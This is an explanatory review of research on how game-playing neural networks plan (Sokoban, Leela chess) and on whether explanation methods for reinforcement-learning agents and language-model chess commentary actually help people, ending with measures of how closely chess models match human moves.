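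These levels were simple and designed for the test. Taufeeque and colleagues used a more precise edit to try to redirect single pushes on hard levels. They succeeded in 49.3% of cases on average, or 82.5% when they counted success in any alternative direction that didn't obviously ruin the level. Edits to the agent's own route had the intended effect in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous count. After the researchers stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. The plan for the boxes affects play on hard levels too, but the network keeps revising it, and unedited information at other squares can counteract an edit at one square.

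### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the network's plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, each laid out like the board, and they identified 59 as path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means the agent will push a box right from there. Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes over the same square.

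When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

The routes grow through convolution kernels, small grids of weights that calculate each square's new activation from the squares around it:

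1. Kernels that detect boxes and targets start short segments of route beside them.
2. Plan-extension kernels lengthen each segment by one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. Weaker kernels let a route turn.
3. Obstacles produce negative activations. The plan-extension kernels carry these back along the segment, which erases the dead end and allows another route to grow.
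4. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

The researchers checked the third step by making the negative activations at a wall positive, and the network then planned a route straight through the wall. They checked the fourth by removing the connections between two competing directions, and both routes stayed active. They also found path channels, plan-extension kernels and this kind of competition in four other networks they trained separately. This evidence makes the explanation unusually strong, although it doesn't cover everything the agent does, such as when it switches from one box to another.

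It is less clear whether this counts as search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no activations that gave the value of each plan, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search. The later work shows that partial routes compete, but the strength of a route isn't an estimate of its reward. In one test, the researchers placed two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. It usually takes short routes only because they connect first.

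The mechanism also explains why the agent, which trained only on 10-by-10 grids, fails on larger levels. On a 40-by-40 level, the activations fade as a route gets longer, and the plan can't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. If each extension kept 90% of the activation, for example, 35% would remain after 10 squares and 4% after 30. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update the memory by 1.2, the agent solved the level. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and the activations elsewhere became chaotic. The agent's aimless moves on the large level therefore came from a signal too weak to cover the distance, not from the lack of a planning method.

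### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a Leela Chess Zero network with its tree search switched off. The network had learned to imitate the results of searches guided by an earlier Leela network. It is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Its attention heads move information between squares. Each head calculates 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, which control how much information one square receives from the other.

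The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker one doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move counting both sides. If the network calculates this line before it chooses the knight move, the activations at h4 should affect the choice.

Activation patching tests this by replacing part of the network's activity:

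1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the correct move.
2. Alter one detail of the position, such as a single piece, in a way that changes the network's answer but hardly affects the weaker network's. Run the network on this version and save its activations.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but at one square in one layer, substitute the saved activations.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, have fallen.

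A large fall in the log odds means the network needed the information at that square. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, lowered them by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

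Attention heads seem to carry this information to the first move. One head in layer 12 often connects the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the weight for that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. A rook head, for example, can carry information from h4 to the squares that a rook on h4 would attack. Blocking this flow in the heads that matched the piece making the third move lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with longer solutions.

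A probe predicted the landing square of the third move with a reported accuracy of 92%, compared with 15% for a probe of an untrained network. The probe also uses the landing square of the first move, and the test covered only puzzles that the network solves and that have a single best line.

The choice of puzzles limits how far all three results generalize. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The results are good evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult tactical positions with forced replies, but not that it does so in every position.

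### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves (the seventh is the player's own fourth). Probes were less accurate for moves further ahead, and for the seventh move they were only somewhat more accurate than probes on an untrained network.

The effects also depended on the pattern of moves. A later move's landing square mattered most when the opponent had just captured the piece the player had last moved and the player then moved elsewhere. It mattered least when the player moved to the square the opponent had just moved to. The same pattern had similar effects early and late in a line, which suggests that the network uses the same mechanism regardless of how far ahead the move is.

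Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of about half. Patching the landing square of one first move made the other more likely. Patching the third move of one line often had the same effect. The network's choice therefore seems to depend on the later consequences of both lines, which is closer to search than following a single line.

Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network could have learned a pattern that links a knight sacrifice to a rook check on the opened file, and that pattern would depend on h4 even if the network never simulated the moves. The evidence for planning is more complete in Sokoban, where researchers can follow a route as the network extends it. Neither chess study tested people on the same positions, so neither can show whether the network looks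 further ahead than a human player does.

### Puzzles that the network solves and then gets wrong

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many positions where the Leela chess network calculates the best move but doesn't play it. They read out a full set of move probabilities after every layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers and passing the result to the policy head. In a tournament between these readouts, the readout of the raw input had an Elo rating of 351, layer 10 had 1,082, layer 13 had 1,670 and the complete network had 2,268.

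The table shows one puzzle as it passes through the network. Black has a queen on d4, a knight on f5 and a rook on e6, and White's king is in the corner on h1. Black wins by sacrificing the knight on g3 with check (Ng3+). White's h-pawn has to capture it, which opens the h-file, and the rook then gives checkmate on h6.

| Readout | Ng3+ (correct) | Qg1+ | Rh6 | Most likely move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
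| Input | 6.5% | 9.2% | 0.0% | Qf2 |
| Layer 4 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | Qxb2 |
| Layer 6 | 26.7% | 22.7% | 2.6% | Ng3+ |
| Layer 9 | 19.0% | 49.0% | 9.4% | Qg1+ |
| Layer 12 | 28.0% | 2.7% | 51.7% | Rh6 |
| Layer 13 | 49.2% | 2.1% | 9.6% | Ng3+ |
| Final output | 87.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% | Ng3+ |

The correct move ranks first at layer 6. It then falls below a check that loses the queen, and later below a premature rook move, but ranks first again in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten when an earlier readout ranks the correct move first but the final output doesn't.

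Using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They counted a puzzle only if the network gave each of the player's correct moves after the first a probability above 50%. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and 45.6% end in checkmate. In 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the network plays a quiet move instead.

The value head rates the position after the correct move above the position after the network's choice in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. But this comparison requires running the network again on both resulting positions, so it doesn't show that the evaluation was available when the network chose its move.

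An early layer might also rank the correct move first by luck, especially with so many readouts. To test this, the researchers repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The landing square of the third move was again unusually influential, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one forgotten checkmate, removing the single attention weight that links the third move to the first reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

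The researchers then took the forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. In 29.9% of them, the correct move no longer ranked first after the researchers removed that one weight. Luck therefore can't explain all the forgotten puzzles. In the other 70%, the solution may depend on several connections at once or on a simpler pattern.

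### A learned preference for safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safety too strongly. They measured this with features from Stockfish 8's evaluation, such as king safety and threats. If $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, and $\Delta c_m$ is the change in a feature that the move causes, the layer's preference for the feature is

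$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\, \Delta c_m$$

A layer's preference for king safety is the average change in king safety across the moves it considers, weighted by the probability it gives each move. If it gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that worsens it by 40, its preference is 14 − 12, or +2. Early and middle layers favoured moves that made threats and exposed the opponent's king. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

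To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, the researchers calculated the direction in activation space that most increases a preference, and pushed the network's activations the opposite way. They recovered the most forgotten puzzles, 71.7%, by intervening just before the last layer to weaken the preference for reducing the opponent's threats. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

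The experiment shows that caution affects these choices, but 71.7% may overstate how often the network had already found the solution and then rejected it for safety. Most of the correct moves are checks or captures that involve a sacrifice, so making the network more aggressive should help even on puzzles where it had calculated nothing. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Overall, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

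In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the first half of the last layer, so the second half usually caused the change. Yet the last layer helps in ordinary games, since the complete network plays about 600 Elo points better than the readout just before it. Part of that benefit may come from a general bias against sacrifices, most of which presumably lose.

### What the move means when the network had found a better one

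The network was trained to match a tree search, not to solve puzzles, but the quiet move is an error by that standard too. Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network to play the sacrifice. The error probably occurs because a preference that suits most training positions carries over to rare ones that it doesn't suit.

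Search can correct the error, but a low initial probability delays the correction. Suppose there are only two candidates, a quiet move to which the policy gives 50% and a winning sacrifice to which it gives 5%. The quiet move's average value is 0.2, and the search treats an untried move as worth 0. Under KataGo's PUCT rule, the search first tries the sacrifice after 30 visits to the quiet move. With a probability of 40%, it would try the sacrifice after two. Sandmann and colleagues found the same effect in Leela. Given enough search, the engine recovered forgotten puzzles, but it needed more search with the final layer's probabilities than with those from the layer before. On puzzles that the network already solved, the final layer's probabilities helped.

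A quiet move by the network alone is therefore poor evidence that it missed the sacrifice. In at least some of these positions, it had calculated the winning line, but a general preference for safety had more influence on its output. The experiments don't show that it judged the particular sacrifice too risky, as a human player who loses their nerve might.

If the full engine plays the same quiet move after a long search, that explanation is much less likely. By then the search has probably examined the sacrifice, and the engine more likely rejected it because of its value estimates for the positions that follow.

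## Explanations made for people and whether they help

Researchers need considerable expertise and access to a Leela network's activations to show that it found a sacrifice before playing a quiet move. People who watch or use an agent need something simpler, such as a short video, a chart, a set of rules or a few sentences. Researchers have designed many such explanations but tested few of them on people. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included a user study.

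Those studies also measure different things. An explanation may help people predict an agent's next action, help them judge how good the agent is or when it will fail, or only leave them satisfied. Suppose someone explains a Pong agent by saying that its paddle follows the ball, when it actually copies the opponent's paddle. A spectator who believes the explanation will predict nearly every move correctly and probably be satisfied, but won't expect the agent to fail when the opponent freezes.

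### Video summaries

HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, turns many hours of an agent's play into a short video. It rates every state the agent visits by its value range and keeps clips around the highest-rated states. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, also skips states that closely resemble those already chosen, so the video doesn't keep repeating similar scenes, such as escapes from a ghost.

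Amir and Amir showed people summaries of three Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training. According to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people judged the agents' relative skill better from these summaries than from clips chosen in other ways. Amir and Amir didn't test whether people could also predict when a particular agent would fail. Huang and colleagues came closer to testing this with their critical states. They concluded from user studies that seeing these states helped people decide whether to use a policy and when to take control from it. One of these studies used two Pong policies with different amounts of training.

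In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether saliency maps make summaries of an agent's behavior more useful. Participants watched Pac-Man agents either in important states or in states likely to come up in ordinary play, with or without saliency maps. Those who saw important states understood the agents much better. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most comparisons, though there was some evidence that they helped people see what information an agent relied on.

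HIGHLIGHTS depends on the agent's value estimates, so its summaries may omit the agent's worst weaknesses. A Ms. Pac-Man agent that hasn't learned to avoid ghosts may give similar values to approaching a ghost and running away from it. The value range is then small, so the summary may leave out the moments when a viewer could see this weakness.

### Splitting an action's value by source of points

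Reward decomposition explains a choice by showing where the agent expects its points to come from. During training, the network learns a separate action value $Q_c$ for each source of reward $c$, and the agent chooses the action with the highest total:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

In the Pac-Man game used in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), the agent earned 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill, and 20, 40, 80 and 160 for successive blue ghosts, and lost 10 for dying. At a junction, its action values might look like this:

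| Source of points | Go left | Go right | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pills | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| Power pills | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Blue ghosts | 0 | 15 | +15 |
| Dying | −1 | −4 | −3 |
| Total | 5 | 17 | +12 |

The agent goes right because its predicted gain from eating ghosts outweighs the predicted loss from eating fewer pills and running a higher risk of dying. The totals alone wouldn't show this.

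The parts add up only if they all assume the same later actions. If the training target for each source used whichever action was best for that source, the network would learn values that the agent can't achieve together. In the table, the highest numbers from each row add up to 24, but neither action is worth more than 17.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward decomposition on 124 people who watched an agent play a simple strategy game. One group got no explanation, one got saliency maps, one got bar charts of the decomposed rewards, and one got both the maps and the charts. The researchers scored how well participants understood the agent, and only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the group with none. With about 31 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from either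 explanation alone.

The 2022 Pac-Man study combined reward decomposition, shown as bar charts, with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video summaries. The bar charts were more useful than the videos for identifying an agent's priorities, and the videos helped further when agents' priorities differed only slightly. This makes sense because the bars show the numbers that the agent compares when it chooses an action. They can't show what on the screen produced those numbers or whether the numbers are right, so an agent that underestimates the danger from a ghost will have a misleadingly short bar for dying.

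### Changed states and sampled futures

A counterfactual state is a slightly altered version of the current state in which the agent would act differently. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained a network to generate images of such states for Atari games. In their user study, people without machine-learning expertise identified a flawed agent more effectively with these images than with a similar real screen or no explanation. Few studies directly test whether explanations help people judge an agent's faults.

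*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) used a different image generator and asked people what mattered most to several Pac-Man agents. People identified the agents' strategies best with its pictures. The study also asked people to compare the agents. Asking which agent is better requires a stated measure, because an agent trained to fear ghosts averaged 944 points and survived for 6,490 steps, while one trained to hunt blue ghosts averaged 2,036 points and survived for 708.

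A generated picture may change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered. STACHE, the method of Elashkin and Grumberg, avoids this by working with a list of variables instead of pixels. It measures the distance between two states as

$$d(s,s') = \sum_{j \in \text{numbers}} |x_j - x'_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{categories}} \mathbb{1}[x_j \ne x'_j]$$

Starting from the current state, the program searches outwards for the nearest states where the agent's action changes. Moving a taxi by two cells counts as a change of 2, and giving the passenger a different destination counts as a change of 1. In one example, a taxi is in the same cell as its passenger, and the agent chooses to pick the passenger up. Changing the destination doesn't affect that choice, but moving either the taxi or the passenger does. The agent therefore responds to the facts that determine whether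 a pickup is possible.

For a Pong agent, the same search could show that slightly moving the opponent's paddle changes the agent's action while moving the ball doesn't. But the method needs variables that a reader can understand, because on raw pixels the smallest change that alters an action might be invisible.

SPOT, from Gozlan and Goldman, shows possible futures instead. It samples actions from the policy, simulates their results, and repeats this from each new state up to a fixed depth, building a tree. It then describes two paths through the tree in text, one that follows the most frequently sampled action at every step and one that begins with the second most frequent action, so a reader can compare what would happen next. SPOT leaves out anything beyond the fixed depth, which is a serious limitation in games where the result of a move appears much later.

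For agents such as DQN, which have action values but no action probabilities, SPOT creates probabilities with a softmax at a temperature of 1. This can misrepresent the agent. When a paddle has no slack, the action values are 0.90, 0 and 0, and a DQN agent would always choose the first action. The softmax gives that action a probability of only 55%, so almost half of the samples would be actions the agent never takes in that situation.

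Elashkin and Grumberg tested STACHE on small grid worlds, and Gozlan and Goldman demonstrated SPOT on a simulated traffic signal. These experiments examined policies and did not test human readers, so it is still unknown whether either method helps people predict an agent's actions or failures.

### Turning a whole policy into a tree

Instead of explaining one choice, distillation replaces the network with something a person can read. The best-known method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). It produces a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, describe the steps:

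1. Let the network play, and record each state with the action the network chooses.
2. Weight each state by $w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, the difference between the state's value and the value of the worst action.
3. Fit a tree to the weighted examples.
4. Let the tree play, record what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches, add these examples to the data, and fit a new tree.

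If the network always picks its highest-valued action, $w(s)$ is the value range. A paddle state with a slack of 30 gets a weight of 0, and one with no slack gets 0.90, so the tree learns mainly from states where a mistake does a lot of harm. The fourth step matters because a tree's early mistakes lead to situations the network would never have reached, and the tree needs examples of how to recover from them.

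The usual measure of how well a tree copies a network is fidelity, the share of states in which they choose the same action:

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\left[\pi_{\text{tree}}(s) = \pi_{\text{network}}(s)\right]$$

A tree with 95% fidelity can still play badly, because fidelity counts all states equally. Suppose a paddle can make a wrong move and still reach the ball in 95 out of 100 states, but not in the other five. A tree that matches the network in those 95 states and chooses wrongly in the other five has 95% fidelity but misses every ball. Even if its errors are spread evenly, a tree with a 95% chance of being right at each of 20 critical moments is right at all of them only 36% of the time.

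Real agents show the same problem. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) distilled a DQN agent for LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, into simpler models. Their decision tree matched 78.0% of the agent's actions but earned only 45.6% of its return. A logistic regression, which gives each action a weighted sum of the inputs and picks the highest, matched 73.0% of the actions and earned 198.4% of the return. Qian and colleagues treat return as the more important measure. That is reasonable for choosing a controller, but a copy that earns twice the agent's return describes the agent poorly.

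Perfect fidelity can be uninformative. One Ms. Pac-Man agent chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a decision tree with no tests matched it every time.

### Readable inputs and misleading credit

A decision tree is easy to read only if the quantities it tests are easy to understand. SCoBots, the agents of Delfosse and colleagues, first identify objects, then calculate relations between them, such as the difference in height between two paddles, and choose actions based on those relations. The researchers could therefore see from a tree that their Pong agent was copying its opponent. This is a convincing example of a readable policy exposing a fault, but the people who read the tree had designed the agent, and ordinary players might not have noticed the fault.

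Qian and colleagues' decision trees for Ms. Pac-Man test 16 unnamed features computed by a neural network. A reader can check that feature 13 is above 0.81 and follow the branches to an action, but still not know whether feature 13 has anything to do with ghosts.

The researchers gave 50 people four questions that asked which action a tree would choose. The feature values in those questions run into the thousands. They fit the tree in an earlier version of the work, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026), but not the tree in the later paper. The earlier tree starts by comparing feature 12 with 14,173. With either tree, a correct answer shows that someone can trace it, but the tree may still disagree with the agent.

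Both papers also use Shapley values, which divide a network's output among its inputs. An input's Shapley value is its average effect over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. With two inputs, the ball's height and the opponent's, the ball's share is

$$\phi_{\text{ball}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\text{ball}) - v(\varnothing)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{opponent})\right]$$

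Here $v$ is the policy's average output over states where the listed inputs have their current values. Suppose a Pong agent uses only the height of the opponent's paddle and is certain to move up in the current state, but moves up 40% of the time overall. The ball and the opponent's paddle are nearly always at the same height, so knowing either height is enough to predict the action, and $v$ rises from 0.4 to 1 for either input. The ball and the paddle each get a share of 0.3, so the ball receives half the credit although the agent doesn't use it.

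Qian and Zhao used Shapley values to choose the tree's training examples. They sorted the values into nine groups, one for each action in Ms. Pac-Man, and took one point on the boundary between each pair of groups, which gave 36 examples. *ReShap* trains its trees on every recorded state instead, so they would be the same without the Shapley values.

Rules and programs are other alternatives to trees. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) wrote chess tactics as logical rules, such as "move a piece to a square from which it attacks two others". They learned the rules from 1,297 moves by human beginners, so the results don't describe a self-taught agent. The rules imitated beginners better than random moves did, and the researchers left testing them on readers to future work.

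### Measuring readability without readers

User studies are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues estimated simulatability without human participants. Simulatability is how easily a person could work out a policy's actions by hand. They translated each policy into a plain Python program with every calculation written out, then measured how long the program took to choose an action and how many bytes it occupied. They used the time to represent the effort of following one decision and the size to represent the effort of reading the whole policy.

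The two measures can give different rankings. A balanced tree with 128 endings contains 127 tests but needs only seven of them to reach an action. Among policies distilled for simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, trees did better than small neural networks on time, but a network could do better on size than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

Some compact policies reached the researchers' target score in Pong, where the input was 20 numbers describing the objects, but none did in Seaquest, where the input was 180 numbers. Readable policies may therefore be hardest to find in complicated games, where people need them most.

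These measures are useful for quickly comparing many policies, and the results agree with earlier user studies that found trees easier to understand than equations. But a computer takes as long to compare two heights as to compare two meaningless features. Simulatability also covers only predicting the next action. Someone who can work out every move of a decision tree that plays Pong may still not realise what will happen when the opponent freezes.

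### Explaining moves in words

A sentence about a chess move can be true and useful to a player without giving the reason the program chose the move. Studies of language explanations usually test only one of these three properties.

In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) tested whether written plans help people play chess. They used Stockfish to find the best moves against up to three replies at each of the opponent's turns, then had o3, a language model trained on human text, turn those moves into a written plan. Thirty university students played puzzles with that plan, with one from a chess manual, or with none. Their score was the estimated probability of winning from the final position. In a harder test, the researchers tried three replies at each of the opponent's turns and continued with the one the student handled worst.

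| Plan given to the student | Opponent follows the main line | Opponent picks the most awkward of three replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| From a chess manual | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| Written by o3 | 0.604 | 0.513 |
| Best possible play | 0.722 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of plan helped. The model's plan did slightly better on the main line and slightly worse away from it, but both differences were small compared with the standard deviations of about 0.13. The students also played the puzzles the plans described, so they may have followed instructions without learning anything they could use elsewhere.

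Names of concepts were much less useful than moves. In a separate test with o3 as the player, a list of themes such as "fork" changed its score from 0.622 to 0.611, while a full written plan raised it to 0.813.

Without access to an engine, language models often get the position wrong. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) split chess commentary into small claims and checked them with chess software. Of the claims that could be checked, GPT-5.4 got 22.0% wrong on its own and 9.2% wrong when it could consult an engine and other chess tools. Commentary can also describe the position accurately and still leave out the point of the move. GPT-5.4 covered about 44% of the experts' main ideas with or without the tools, and the best model covered 58.3%.

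*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a language model connected directly to the activations of a Leela network. QUEEN gives a move, the continuation it expects and an explanation in prose. It learned by writing about the positions its candidate moves led to, combining what it wrote into an explanation of the original position, and training on the result. Seven rounds of this training raised its rating from 1,782 to 2,697, close to the median grandmaster's on the same scale and well above GPT-5.6-Sol's 2,071.

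The rating shows that QUEEN's advice is good, and readers can check the expected line. The researchers used language models to judge the coherence of the prose, but such judges can miss factual errors. In an example from Hebbar and colleagues, a judge gave 4.9 out of 5 to a comment in which two of the three main claims were false. None of QUEEN's scores measures faithfulness, which is whether an explanation describes what led to the choice.

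Explanations can also be unfaithful when the model has the right information. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained language models so that the activations behind an explanation would contain the answer given by a checking program. In Go, a probe of the activations behind the commentary could identify, with 81% accuracy, which of ten bands contained KataGo's estimated chance of winning. In a programming task, probe accuracy was 98.6%, yet the fluent explanations described unrelated algorithms. The Go result therefore doesn't show that the commentary expressed KataGo's estimate.

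The patching test that Jenner and colleagues used on chess puzzles could check faithfulness more directly. Suppose an explanation attributes a knight sacrifice to a later checkmate on h4, but disrupting the network's activations for h4 leaves the sacrifice just as likely. Then the network probably didn't choose the sacrifice because of that checkmate, even if the checkmate is a good reason to play it.

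### Feeling informed and being right

Critical states and counterfactual pictures have the most direct evidence for helping people judge when an agent will fail or whether it is flawed. HIGHLIGHTS helps people compare agents' skill, and reward decomposition helps them identify an agent's priorities. There is less evidence that explanations help people predict an agent's actions. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested this for teams of agents. Its explanations helped people answer more questions about what the team would do, and people rated them higher than a simpler alternative.

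Satisfaction is the easiest outcome to improve, and some studies report little else. Satisfaction ratings are good evidence of what people like to read. In *CausalXRL* (2026), users gave one version of the explanations an average of 4.63 out of 5 for helping them understand the agents. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), people rated a method that identifies strategically important states as more complete and easier to understand than a version of VIPER.

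Towers and colleagues checked whether ratings also indicate understanding. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents: one was rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people then saw game screens with explanations and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

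| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but with the sentence they did only slightly better than guessing. They rated the reward forecast lowest, although it came second in accuracy. Most of its advantage came from the agent whose goal was to die, because only that agent's forecasts included negative rewards. For the other three goals, accuracy averaged about 30%. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

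The video's success isn't very surprising, because the video shows the agent pursuing its goal. The study didn't compare it with an ordinary clip of the agent playing, which might have worked just as well. The study also had no group that saw the screens without an explanation.

People's confidence predicted their accuracy only for the video. With the video, people who felt very confident were right 60.3% of the time, compared with 31.2% for those who felt unconfident. With the sentence stating the next action, very confident answers were right 20.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

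## How machine moves differ from human moves

People often call a program's play inhuman because one move surprised them. The best-known case is Move 37 from AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol.

### Move 37

The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Go players learn to play it on the third or fourth line from the edge. A shoulder hit on the fifth line lets the opponent take secure territory along the fourth, which is conventionally considered too generous. In an account that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver says players were so shocked that they suspected the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Dean (2026) writes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that commentators agreed almost unanimously that no human would play the move. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game.

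AlphaGo's engineers checked its calculations and found that it had estimated the chance of a human playing Move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. With 36 stones already on the board, about 325 points were free, so someone choosing at random would play the move roughly 30 times as often. The estimate therefore implies that people avoid it.

AlphaGo could make this estimate because it had first learned from human games, which contained 30 million moves according to Discover's *Go, Go AlphaGo*. On Google Arts & Culture, Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version, calls AlphaGo's decisions "unencumbered by the tradition, theory, and teaching of human play." That description better suits the later AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself. Such a program has no information about how people play, so measuring how much its moves differ from theirs requires a second model trained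 on human games.

The figure is also hard to verify from one move. If the network's estimates are accurate, people should have played about 100 of every million moves that it rated at 1 in 10,000. Move 37 became famous because it was surprising, so it can't show how often AlphaGo's moves differed from a professional's.

### Counting matching moves

A broader measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a model's top choice is the move that a person actually played:

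$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_a p(a \mid s_i) = a_i\right]$$

Here $s_i$ is a position from a human game, $a_i$ is the player's move and $p$ is the model's probability for each move. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured this using chess games from the website Lichess. They built nine test sets, one for each 100-point range of ratings from 1100 to 1900, each with about 500,000 positions. They left out moves made with under 30 seconds left, and also the first ten moves of each game, counting both sides, because players often know them by heart.

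Stockfish matched 33 to 41% of the human moves, and the best version of Leela Chess Zero matched 46%. The researchers then trained Maia, which uses the same kind of network as Leela but learns to predict human moves. Each of its nine versions learned from 12 million games by players in one rating range and chose moves without a tree search. The versions reported in detail peaked at 50.8 to 52.9% accuracy, usually on players rated close to those they had learned from.

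Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. They compared the models on the 2020 test positions, grouped by the players' rating:

| Model | Up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Over 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching 3 moves deep | 36.2% | 38.3% | 40.7% |
| Stockfish, searching 15 moves deep | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
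| Leela, weakest version tested | 40.5% | 44.5% | 48.7% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Maia trained on players rated 1100 | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Maia trained on players rated 1900 | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

Chess engines' moves match human moves more often as the human players get stronger. Leela, which was trained without human games, matches the moves of players rated over 2000 better than the version of Maia trained on games by 1100-rated players does.

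*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3, the current version, matched the player's move in 57.1% of positions in a different set of 884,049 from fast games, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. Its advantage grows with the players' rating. Some of the improvement comes from extra information, since Maia-3, unlike Maia-2, receives the last eight positions and can pick up a plan already under way.

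*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) gives figures for a smaller Maia-3 at the highest ratings: 62.4% for players rated 2500 to 2600, 60.8% for 2800 to 2900 and 61.1% above 3000. These figures aren't comparable with the 57.1%, because Carlson kept nearly all the opening moves, which are easier to predict.

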